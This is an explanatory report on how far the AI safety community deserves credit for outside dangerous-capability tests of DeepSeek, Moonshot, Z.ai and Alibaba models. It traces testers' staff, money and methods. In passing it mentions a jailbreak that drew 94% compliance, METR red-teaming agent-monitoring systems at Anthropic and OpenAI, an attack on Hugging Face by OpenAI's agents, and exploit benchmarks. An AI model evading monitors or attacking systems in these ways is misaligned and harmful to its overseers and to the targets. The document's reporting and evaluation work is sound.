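# How much credit the AI safety community deserves for outside tests of developers it has few ties with

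## What is being credited, and which tests are at issue?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon, or acting for long stretches without human control. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside evaluators run them on models they did not build. The outside evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits, and academics who write benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that produce a score). Many of them drew staff, methods or money from the AI safety community, the people, organisations and funders who work on AI mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Some of the developers whose models they test have almost no ties to that community. How much credit the community deserves for those tests depends on what counts as a contribution and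 on what would have happened without it.

One such test was of DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI models act on their own, published the results on 12 February 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* states at the top that METR has no affiliation with DeepSeek and ran the tests on a copy of the model hosted by a third party. METR's staff gave the model 83 tasks, many involving cyberattacks, AI research, or a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. The tasks would take a human expert between five minutes and eight hours, and METR had hired experts to attempt them and timed their work. It then fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The estimate was about 30 minutes, roughly where the best models had been six months earlier.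 METR found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models, though its staff had done only basic work to draw out what the model could do and had not checked whether it could hide its abilities.

Several groups could be credited with bringing dangerous-capability testing to DeepSeek. METR did the work, and its donors paid for it. Other people had spent years arguing that models need such tests and working out how to run them. DeepSeek made the test possible by publishing its model, and a hosting company ran the copy. One could also say that nobody brought testing to DeepSeek, because METR tested the model, and the company may have carried on exactly as before. The phrase can refer to either the model or the company, and a lot of loose talk about influence relies on confusing the two.

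Funders want this settled so they can judge their grants accurately. A foundation that judges its grants to safety groups only by what changed at OpenAI and Anthropic will miss whatever those grants did, through a tester, at Alibaba or Moonshot, but it will overrate the grants if it claims credit for all of the tester's work. Historians of the field want to know whether testing spread through personal contact or through institutions that grew beyond the community they came from. Some critics think that a small network has too much influence over how governments test AI. Their complaint relies on the same facts about testers' origins as a funder's claim to credit, and it should meet the same standard of evidence.

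### Who belongs to the safety community

People disagree about who belongs to the AI safety community, and the amount of credit it deserves depends heavily on the definition. A narrow definition covers people employed or funded by an organisation founded to reduce catastrophic AI risk. A broad one covers anyone who uses ideas or tools that originated in the community.

The broad criterion is a poor basis for credit, although it reflects the fact that ideas spread beyond the organizations whose staff develop them. It would count a Commerce Department official as a member of the community for approving a cyber test that uses a safety nonprofit's tool, which the official would not expect. It would also count DeepSeek's engineers as members once they ran a safety benchmark, so the community's influence on DeepSeek would then partly be influence on itself.

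So the narrow criterion is the better one for membership, though it excludes people who move. A researcher who spends three years at a safety nonprofit and then takes a government job no longer counts as a member, even though they bring the same skills and outlook to the new job. What such people bring is part of lineage, which here means the staff, methods and money that an outside evaluator took from the safety community. Recording lineage separately from membership makes it possible to ask how much an evaluator owes to the community without assuming that the evaluator belongs to it.

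Government test centres count as outside evaluators even where their founders worried about catastrophic risk. If they counted as members of the community, their tests would be the community's own work by definition, whatever the evidence showed. METR is harder to place. If its founders set it up to reduce catastrophic risk, then it is a member on the narrow criterion, and its DeepSeek tests are more closely tied to the community than a government's tests are.

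### Weakly tied developers and open weights

A developer is weakly tied if it has few links to the safety community through staff, funding or working relationships. Ties vary in degree, and working relationships are the easiest to observe. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels each of its tests either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of thirteen entries from March 2023 to November 2025, ten are labelled "Partnership", and all ten concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

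A label of this kind describes how one evaluator arranged one test, not who works at a company or who invested in it, so a developer labeled "No company involvement" could still employ people from safety groups. xAI and Meta don't appear in METR's list under either label, but both are American companies that hire from much the same pool of researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic and deal with the same government. Absence from one nonprofit's list is thin evidence of a weak tie, so it is sensible to treat both as borderline and to distrust any estimate that changes much when they are reclassified. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are clearer cases of developers with few ties to the safety community.

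These four developers also all publish open-weight models, which matters more to a tester than where they are based. A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. They can refuse a tester an account, limit the number of requests, or alter the model halfway through a test. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking permission.

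The procedure is fairly simple, and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) it did not require Z.ai's agreement at any stage. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing centre for AI models. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and loaded it onto cloud servers that CAISI controlled, so they sent no queries to Z.ai's own service. To check their setup, they reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results.

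Testers still gain something from a developer's consent. CAISI tested the capabilities of the strongest American closed models on versions with some of the safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, and CAISI presumably got them by arrangement with the developers. Testers of open-weight models don't need such an arrangement, because anyone who hosts a model can get around its safeguards. Attackers can do the same, which makes the tests more urgent. Open weights also make it harder to divide the credit, because DeepSeek and Z.ai themselves removed the main obstacle to independent testing of their models when they chose to publish them.

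### The record of tests

The American centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety", and Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis towards secure innovation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* describes the order's effects at NASA, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from late October 2026, uses the centre's new name. All the centre's tests in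 the table below date from when it was called CAISI.

METR followed its first DeepSeek test with a second in March 2025, on the reasoning model R1, and its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* repeats the statement that METR had no affiliation with the company. In September CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, with results reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the centre). CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, and in April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it operated itself. The next model tested was GLM-5.2. The most recent government test in the series is CAISI's joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

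| Published | Tester | Model | Access | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Feb 2025 | METR | DeepSeek-V3 | Third-party host; "No company involvement" | Even odds of success on 30-minute tasks; about 6 months behind the frontier |
| 5 Mar 2025 | METR | DeepSeek-R1 | Third-party host; "No company involvement" | Even odds on 35-minute tasks; about 7 months behind |
| 27 Jun 2025 | METR | DeepSeek and Qwen models | "No company involvement" | METR's list gives date and label only |
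| 30 Sep 2025 | CAISI (NIST) | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Open-weight models | Behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| 12 Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight model | Most capable Chinese model at release; behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights on cloud hardware that CAISI ran | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| 8 Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Weights from Hugging Face on CAISI's servers | Probably the most capable open-weight model at release; cyber skills similar to a US model of February 2026 |
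| 23 Jul 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Tested around the time of the planned weight release | Step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models |

The lags in the last column were measured in different ways, so they cannot be read as a trend. METR compared models on its own agent tasks. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag using item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities to the scores from all its benchmarks, puts them on a scale, and looks for the date at which American models had reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the best American model in the comparison scored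 1260, a gap that gives the American model more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The estimated lag depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks put V4 level with American models about two months old, while the selection CAISI had fixed in advance put it level with one eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's finding of a widening gap with an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed fairly steady.

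Not everything in these reports is a dangerous-capability test, though most of METR's tasks qualify. NIST's announcement of the September 2025 results deals as much with price, the spread of Chinese models, and how often DeepSeek's answers echoed Communist Party narratives. Its security findings concern misuse more directly. Under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, only one of nine benchmarks was about cyberattacks, and CAISI estimated V4's score on it from a subset of the tasks. The GLM-5.2 report covers dangerous capabilities more fully. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber questions but never refused to work on software exploits when the task had no malicious framing, and that it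 answered sensitive biological questions more readily than American models did. If the safety community deserves credit for bringing dangerous-capability tests to these developers, that credit applies to those parts of the reports and not to the price comparisons.

The joint test of Kimi K3 comes closest to a pure case, since it covered only cyberattacks. Its main exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had managed six or seven in ten. The network has no defenders and contains a deliberate path to the goal, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model can attack small, poorly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. It is less clear than for GLM-5.2 that downloaded weights made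 the test possible. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the testers wrote that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests.

Since October 2026, most additions to the record have come from commercial testers. On 23 November the Israeli security firm A Security released a comparison of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the firm planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several newly built web applications and had each model direct the same set of attacking agents three times. DeepSeek's model had the best result, finding 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, and GLM 5.3 was the only model to find each one at least once. These findings need not contradict CAISI's results,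 because the task was narrow, the comparison left out Anthropic's models, and the services that ran the models affected cost and speed. For the question of credit, the tester matters more than the result, because a security company had its own reasons to run this kind of test on two Chinese models.

Scale AI, an American company that builds tests and training data, also published a chemistry benchmark in late October under an agreement with the government centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. FedScoop's account does not name the models' developers.

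In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, Garance Burke described the centre as a body with $10 million a year and no permanent head that had stopped publishing its research. That last claim is too broad, since the centre still publishes methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help a model gives its user. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the assessment of "adversary" systems among the centre's duties, but the newest test among its news items is of GLM-5.2. The centre's public tests of Chinese models appear to stop in July 2026, which is a reason for caution about crediting the community with a lasting practice of government testing.

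### From the community to the developer

The safety community can affect a developer directly, through its own contact with the company, or indirectly, through an outside evaluator that the community helped to build. The indirect route has three causal links: the community affects the evaluator, the evaluator affects the test, and the test affects the developer. Each link involves a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

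The link from community to tester depends on whether METR or CAISI would have had comparable people, methods and money if the community had supplied none. An evaluator's origins in the community are evidence about this link only. The link from tester to test depends on whether anyone else would have run similar tests on DeepSeek or Kimi models if those evaluators had not existed. A Security's comparison and the White House plan that directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models both bear on this. The link from test to developer requires the company to have done something differently because of the result. If any of the three links fails altogether, the community has no influence on the developer by this route. A common mistake is to infer from the presence of former safety researchers on an evaluator's staff that the community shaped the companies whose models they test.

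How far along the chain one has to go depends on the outcome one wants to credit. If the outcome is public knowledge of what Kimi K3 can do, the chain ends with the test. A day after publication, Shen (2026) reported in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, that the model had scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Officials and corporate customers can act on that figure whether or not Moonshot cares about it. But to claim credit for spreading a testing norm among Chinese developers, meaning a shared expectation that someone tests each model for dangerous capabilities and reports the results, one has to follow the chain all the way to the company.

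The early signs at that end are weak. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, sixteen months after METR's first DeepSeek report, it published no results of its own on cyberattacks, agent security or safeguards, as CAISI noted for each. Many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. They may still do a lot of testing in private, and at least one company, Moonshot, has acted on the hazard. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from a model's training data, and that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Moonshot may have removed the material because foreign governments had tested its models, because it expected trouble from Beijing, or because its own engineers thought it wise. The removal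 alone does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would give the outside evaluators, and through them the safety community, a share of the credit.

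## How much of the testers' staff and money came from the safety community?

### METR's people

METR started as an evaluations project, called ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety organisation. *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of the safety community publishes, describes ARC as a nonprofit that tries to work out how to align future AI systems with human interests. Beth Barnes set up the project in 2022. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it announced its present name and the end of its "incubation period".

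The project focused on catastrophic risk from the beginning. Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, a listing on a donation platform run by people in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers), described the work as assessing whether leading AI systems "could pose catastrophic risks to civilization". METR still names loss of human control over AI as its main concern. By the narrow criterion, METR is therefore part of the safety community, and its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models are the community's own work. For the two government institutes, most of the dispute is about their link to the community.

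Barnes came to ARC from commercial AI developers, not a safety nonprofit. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets, studied ways for people to supervise models on tasks that are hard to check, and examined code-writing models for misalignment before release. Much of this was safety work, but the two companies paid for it. If the community wants credit for training METR's founder, OpenAI and DeepMind can claim some of it too.

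METR's tax filing for 2024, the last full year before its DeepSeek tests, shows further links to ARC, where METR began. ProPublica's summary of the filing, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists eleven paid officers and key employees. Among them is METR's secretary and treasurer, Kyle Scott, who had handled operations at ARC. Six of the eleven, including Barnes, had received part of their pay from a related organisation, probably ARC, since the team had only just separated from it. The summary also lists one unpaid director, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit.

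METR's current staff includes well-known people from the safety community, such as Ajeya Cotra, a former grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who came from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Both joined after METR published its last test of Chinese models in June 2025, so their careers aren't evidence about those tests. METR has also begun to recruit more widely. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions researchers from leading PhD programmes, contractors who became permanent staff, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit.

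The percentage of METR's staff who came from the safety community depends on an arbitrary choice about how much prior involvement to require. A staff member might have advised a safety foundation, done a few months of contract work on alignment, or left a doctorate in computer science to join METR. The more junior staff entered the community by joining METR. It is safer to give no percentage and say only that the people who founded and ran METR came mostly from safety work.

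### METR's money

METR's funders have come from a wider group than its founders. ProPublica lists $13,603,035 in contributions to METR for 2024, which was 99.7% of its revenue, and $8.2 million in expenses. METR's net assets at the end of the year equalled that year's surplus to the dollar, which suggests that 2024 was the first year it kept books separate from ARC's.

Before the DeepSeek tests, METR's largest grant with a published amount came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The initiative brings together donors for large projects in many fields, not just AI. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to jointly develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of this was for METR. METR describes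 this as its first funding on an institutional scale.

The other donors METR names range from safety-community funders to general philanthropies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, belongs to the safety community on almost any definition. Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden run pooled funds and have close ties to effective altruism. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are general philanthropies. METR also thanks the software entrepreneur Dylan Field, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

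METR does not give amounts for these names, and figures for individual grants from other sources need checking. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a record in a machine-made database, lists $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. But the database's automatic check matched that record to a grant of the same amount in a 2023 round, which went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. METR confirms that it has had support through the fund, but the $548,000 is too uncertain to use in any calculation until the fund's own records confirm it.

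ARC's early funding is closer to the community. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when the evaluations team was part of ARC. Safety funders therefore seem to have helped pay for the team's incubation, and more general philanthropists then paid for much of the expansion. A funder in the community could still argue that its early money made METR credible enough for the Audacious Project to support. That may be true, but the list of donors doesn't show what the later donors would have done without that early money.

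In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. This is more than five times its contributions for all of 2024, although a commitment may cover several years of spending. The money can't have paid for METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it published more than a year earlier. The projects METR listed for the money include tracking how far AI speeds up AI research, evaluating developers' monitoring systems, and investigating incidents. Most of these projects need a developer's cooperation, so the money will probably help METR's work with American companies more than its work on companies it has no dealings with.

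METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* extends the rule to donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule does not cover free use of models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement on the Alignment Forum, acknowledged compute credits and non-public access from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. Such support matters less to the DeepSeek tests, which METR ran on copies of the models hosted by a third party.

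### The British and American institutes

The British state pays for the AI Security Institute, so the safety community's share of its funding is close to zero. The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money and a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair. It also gives money to the community, as one of METR's donors.

The taskforce drew its people from the safety community, government and universities. By September 2023 its advisory board included Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had begun to warn publicly about catastrophic risk. The deputy national security adviser and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, were also members. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's office, and its first senior researchers came from Oxford and Cambridge.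 Two of its first four technical partners were safety organisations, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, and the other two were a computer security firm and a group that works on public participation in technology.

Later appointments followed the same pattern. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led safety research at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI and helped found a research centre on AI governance in Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. People with safety backgrounds held some of the main technical posts, while officials held much of the authority over budgets and priorities. Both groups plausibly contributed to a test such as the simulated network attack on Kimi K3. GCHQ and the security industry already had long experience of attacking networks when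 people began to ask whether language models could do it.

The American institute's first leadership team was less closely connected to the community, except for Christiano, whom the Commerce Department appointed as head of AI safety in April 2024. The other six leaders had mostly come from government and universities. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the White House, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a long-serving NIST scientist. Counting Christiano as one of seven understates the connection, because his post was the closest of the seven to dangerous-capability testing. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models for capabilities that might threaten national security.

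It is harder to connect Christiano with the tests of Chinese models. The first appeared in September 2025, seventeen months after his appointment, and by then the institute had a new name and a different emphasis, and was under a new administration. LessWrong lists a post by Christiano titled "Returning to ARC" and dated 4 August 2026, about two weeks after the joint test of Kimi K3. He may have shaped the methods and hired some of the people who used them, or the later team may have started again to meet the new administration's requirements. The public record of appointments does not show which happened, or how many of the technical staff who tested the DeepSeek and Moonshot models had worked for safety groups.

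Membership of joint bodies provides little further evidence. METR belongs to the consortium that NIST set up around the institute, but so did more than 200 other organisations when it opened, including the large technology companies. CAISI's budget is public money, so it is easier to establish how much of its funding came from the community than how many of its staff did.

Christiano founded the organisation that incubated METR, advised the British taskforce and then held a senior post in the American institute. Someone who lists the community's connections tester by tester will count him three times and may conclude that the community influenced all three independently. The three connections are not independent, because all of them would have changed if he had gone into another field in 2021.

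### Benchmark authors

The people who write benchmarks vary even more than the institutes do in their ties to the safety community. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it belongs to the community, and its benchmarks are community work just as METR's tests are. SecureBio is harder to classify. It set out to prevent catastrophic pandemics and came to AI because models might help someone cause one. It falls just outside the community on the narrow criterion, although it has much the same funders and its staff worry about some of the same outcomes.

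Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and publishes benchmarks, has the clearest funding record. Its *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling more than $34 million between March 2025 and October 2026. Two-thirds of that is a single $22.7 million grant from October 2026, which came too late to affect any test up to the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. A smaller grant of $70,000 in March 2025 was for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems.

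Coefficient Giving can fairly claim that its FrontierMath grant helped Epoch measure how capable models are, including models from developers with few ties to the safety community. But the grant was one contribution among several. OpenAI, a commercial developer, had paid for much of the benchmark's development, as Epoch acknowledged in January 2025. FrontierMath is also a mathematics benchmark, not a dangerous-capability test, so it doesn't show whether those models could help with an attack.

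University groups also write benchmarks, often with philanthropic grants. Their funding is best traced separately for each benchmark, because one laboratory may write a cyber test with a safety foundation's money and a test of medical knowledge with a government's. A grant to the university, or even to the professor behind a benchmark, is weak evidence of who paid for it.

| Tester or benchmark author | Staff from the safety community | Money from the safety community |
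|---|---|---|
| METR | High: founder and early leaders came mostly from safety work, some of it at AI companies | Mixed: safety funders backed ARC and still contribute; the Audacious Project and general foundations are also major donors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mixed: safety researchers in senior technical posts, with officials, academics and people from GCHQ | Very low: public money |
| CAISI | Present in one key post from April 2024; unsettled for those who tested Chinese models in 2025–26 | Very low: public money |
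| Center for AI Safety | High: a member of the community | High |
| SecureBio | Borderline: founded to prevent pandemics | Some, in amounts that need confirmation |
| Epoch AI | Mixed | High: Coefficient Giving is a major funder |

The three testers in the first rows produced almost all the tests in the record, and only METR is closely connected to the community through both its staff and its money. Government-funded bodies ran all the published tests of Chinese models since July 2025, except those by commercial firms. If the community's money helped bring about the government tests, it did so less directly than through a grant to the tester, perhaps by training its staff or paying for the tools they used.

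### Why a CV is weak evidence

The staff column shows where people used to work, which isn't enough to judge their influence in the new job. A researcher from a safety nonprofit may bring a practical skill, such as getting a model to show everything it can do, and otherwise follow the instructions of the department that hired them. In that case the community deserves some credit for the training, but it didn't choose the question or the model. Someone else with the same CV might persuade a reluctant manager to add a biological weapons test that nobody else had planned.

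The safety community can also influence people who never worked for it. Hogarth had been an entrepreneur and an investor, and had not worked for any of the community's organisations, so a narrow definition of lineage that counts only former safety staff would leave him out. Yet two months before the British government made him chair of its taskforce, he published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI", and he brought many of the community's concerns into government. A broader definition would include him, but it has the defects already described.

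An estimate of credit depends most on whether the testers could have been replaced. Suppose that eight of the ten people on a government testing team came from safety groups, and that for six of those eight posts the government had an equally good second choice from a university or a security firm. The community supplied 80% of the team, but the government would have lacked an equally good candidate without it for only two posts, or 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the shortlists needed to calculate real ones, but the gap between the two figures could easily be this large.

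Some evidence suggests that good replacements are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even after raising a lot of money. If a well-funded employer with a strong reputation can't find enough people, a government that pays less may have had few alternatives to the candidates the safety community had trained. This argument is stronger for 2023 and 2024, when hardly anyone else was doing this work, than for 2026, when consulting and security firms had started to sell similar tests. But even if few researchers can assess whether an AI agent might escape control, many security engineers could run a cyber benchmark on downloaded weights.

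### The dispute of September 2026

METR's background became a public controversy after 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. He named METR as an example, and critics asked whether it was independent of the companies it would be checking, particularly Anthropic.

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the most widely read accusation in a long post on X two days later. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly five million views and said that Protos had not verified its claims. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, held Anthropic shares whose value supported two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these in turn supported METR. If so, METR, which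 evaluates Anthropic, would depend on money that grew when Anthropic did well.

The first part of this chain is well supported. Moskovitz has confirmed that his foundation holds Anthropic shares, and Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation, and Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not mention Anthropic by name. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures among its donors, but it says it has many others, and a pooled fund could pass on money from either. The clearest link is Open Philanthropy's funding of ARC in 2022, but that was before METR became independent and before Moskovitz moved the shares into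 a nonprofit in early 2025.

SE Gyges (2026) makes a better argument in the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, relying mostly on METR's own disclosures. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. It argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. It also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. These last two objections don't depend on METR's origins in the safety community, and a new nonprofit staffed entirely from outside that community would face them too.

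Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* for Axios, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing testers were too close to the leading companies. Critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended, and METR repeated that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people who had worked at the laboratories were well placed to evaluate models.

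METR's reply about funding is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic pays its own examiner, but not to SE Gyges's complaint, which is about friendships and a shared office and relies on evidence METR itself had published. The two sides are partly applying different standards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October when the company began to give METR employee-like access, defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet most of that test, with some doubt over the free credits, but would find the rules for auditors much harder to meet. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and Accenture at least comes from well outside the safety community.

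Admirers of the community's influence point to the same small group of people and funders as Bass and SE Gyges do. An admirer takes this as evidence that the community spread the practice of testing, while a critic takes it as evidence that a clique controls it. Where the testers' staff and money came from is not enough to support either view. A critic would need to find a result that METR softened or a test that it avoided because of its ties, and an admirer would need to find a test that a team with a different background would not have run.

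METR's published work is some evidence against the critics' view, because it includes findings that a tester who wanted only to protect its friends would be unlikely to publish. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October found more. However, both companies had agreed to the exercises, and close ties could affect which questions METR asks even if it doesn't hide any answers.

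For DeepSeek, the worry would instead be that testers who know people at OpenAI and Anthropic might treat a Chinese rival too harshly. The results show little sign of that. METR's estimates of DeepSeek's lag were slightly shorter than the later one from CAISI, which has weaker ties to the safety community. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it gives no reason to think that METR's origins in that community made it judge DeepSeek more harshly.

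## How much of the testing method came from the safety community?

Methods are easier to trace than the influence of a former colleague, because testers usually name the benchmarks they use and benchmark authors usually name their employers and funders. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good one to examine because CAISI describes nearly every component in an appendix.

The testing method has twenty components. Eighteen are sets of questions or tasks, one is the software that ran many of them, and one is the statistical method that converted the scores to a single scale. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on twelve of the task sets. Nine of these measure ability, two measure how readily the model helps with harmful requests, and one measures how easily an attacker can take over an agent that runs on the model. The other six sets are older benchmarks, for which CAISI gives no GLM-5.2 scores. It used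 other models' results on them to help put old and new models on the same scale.

### The cyber benchmarks

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each bug, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build an attack. Most earlier benchmarks recorded only success or failure, but *ExploitBench* records sixteen achievements, from reaching the faulty line of code, through crashing the program and reading or writing its memory, to running the attacker's own code. Automatic checks verify each one, so no language model has to judge the result.

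Both researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws. Anthropic gave them free use of its models and access to an unreleased one, but they write that Anthropic had no part in the measurements. They chose V8 because billions of devices run it and Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such bug, which are reasons any security researcher would recognise. The link to the safety community is weak at most. Without their work, CAISI would still have had a rough substitute in ExploitGym, which another group had released four days earlier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, some of them in V8, but it records only passes and failures and relies partly on a language model as judge.

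ExploitBench was also an outside test of dangerous capabilities in Chinese developers' models, run by a university group with no clear debt to the safety community. Lee and Brumley published results for Z.ai's GLM 5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7 two months before CAISI's report. Without coaching, GLM 5.1 gained some control over memory inside V8's protective sandbox on three bugs. The other two models did so on none, and none of the three managed to run its own code.

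CAISI built the other current cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, by picking 285 hard problems from a training platform at Arizona State University. In these "capture the flag" problems, players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Universities, companies and governments hold new capture-the-flag contests every year, so CAISI could have found its problems elsewhere.

The community's money went into two of the older benchmarks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 professional-level problems from four contests and rated each by how long the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The work was done at Stanford with funding from Open Philanthropy. Two similar collections already existed, InterCode-CTF and one from New York University, but their problems were easier and came from contests for school and university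 students. Britain's institute and OpenAI also had contest-based tests, which they kept private. The grant therefore paid for a harder, public version of something that several groups were already making.

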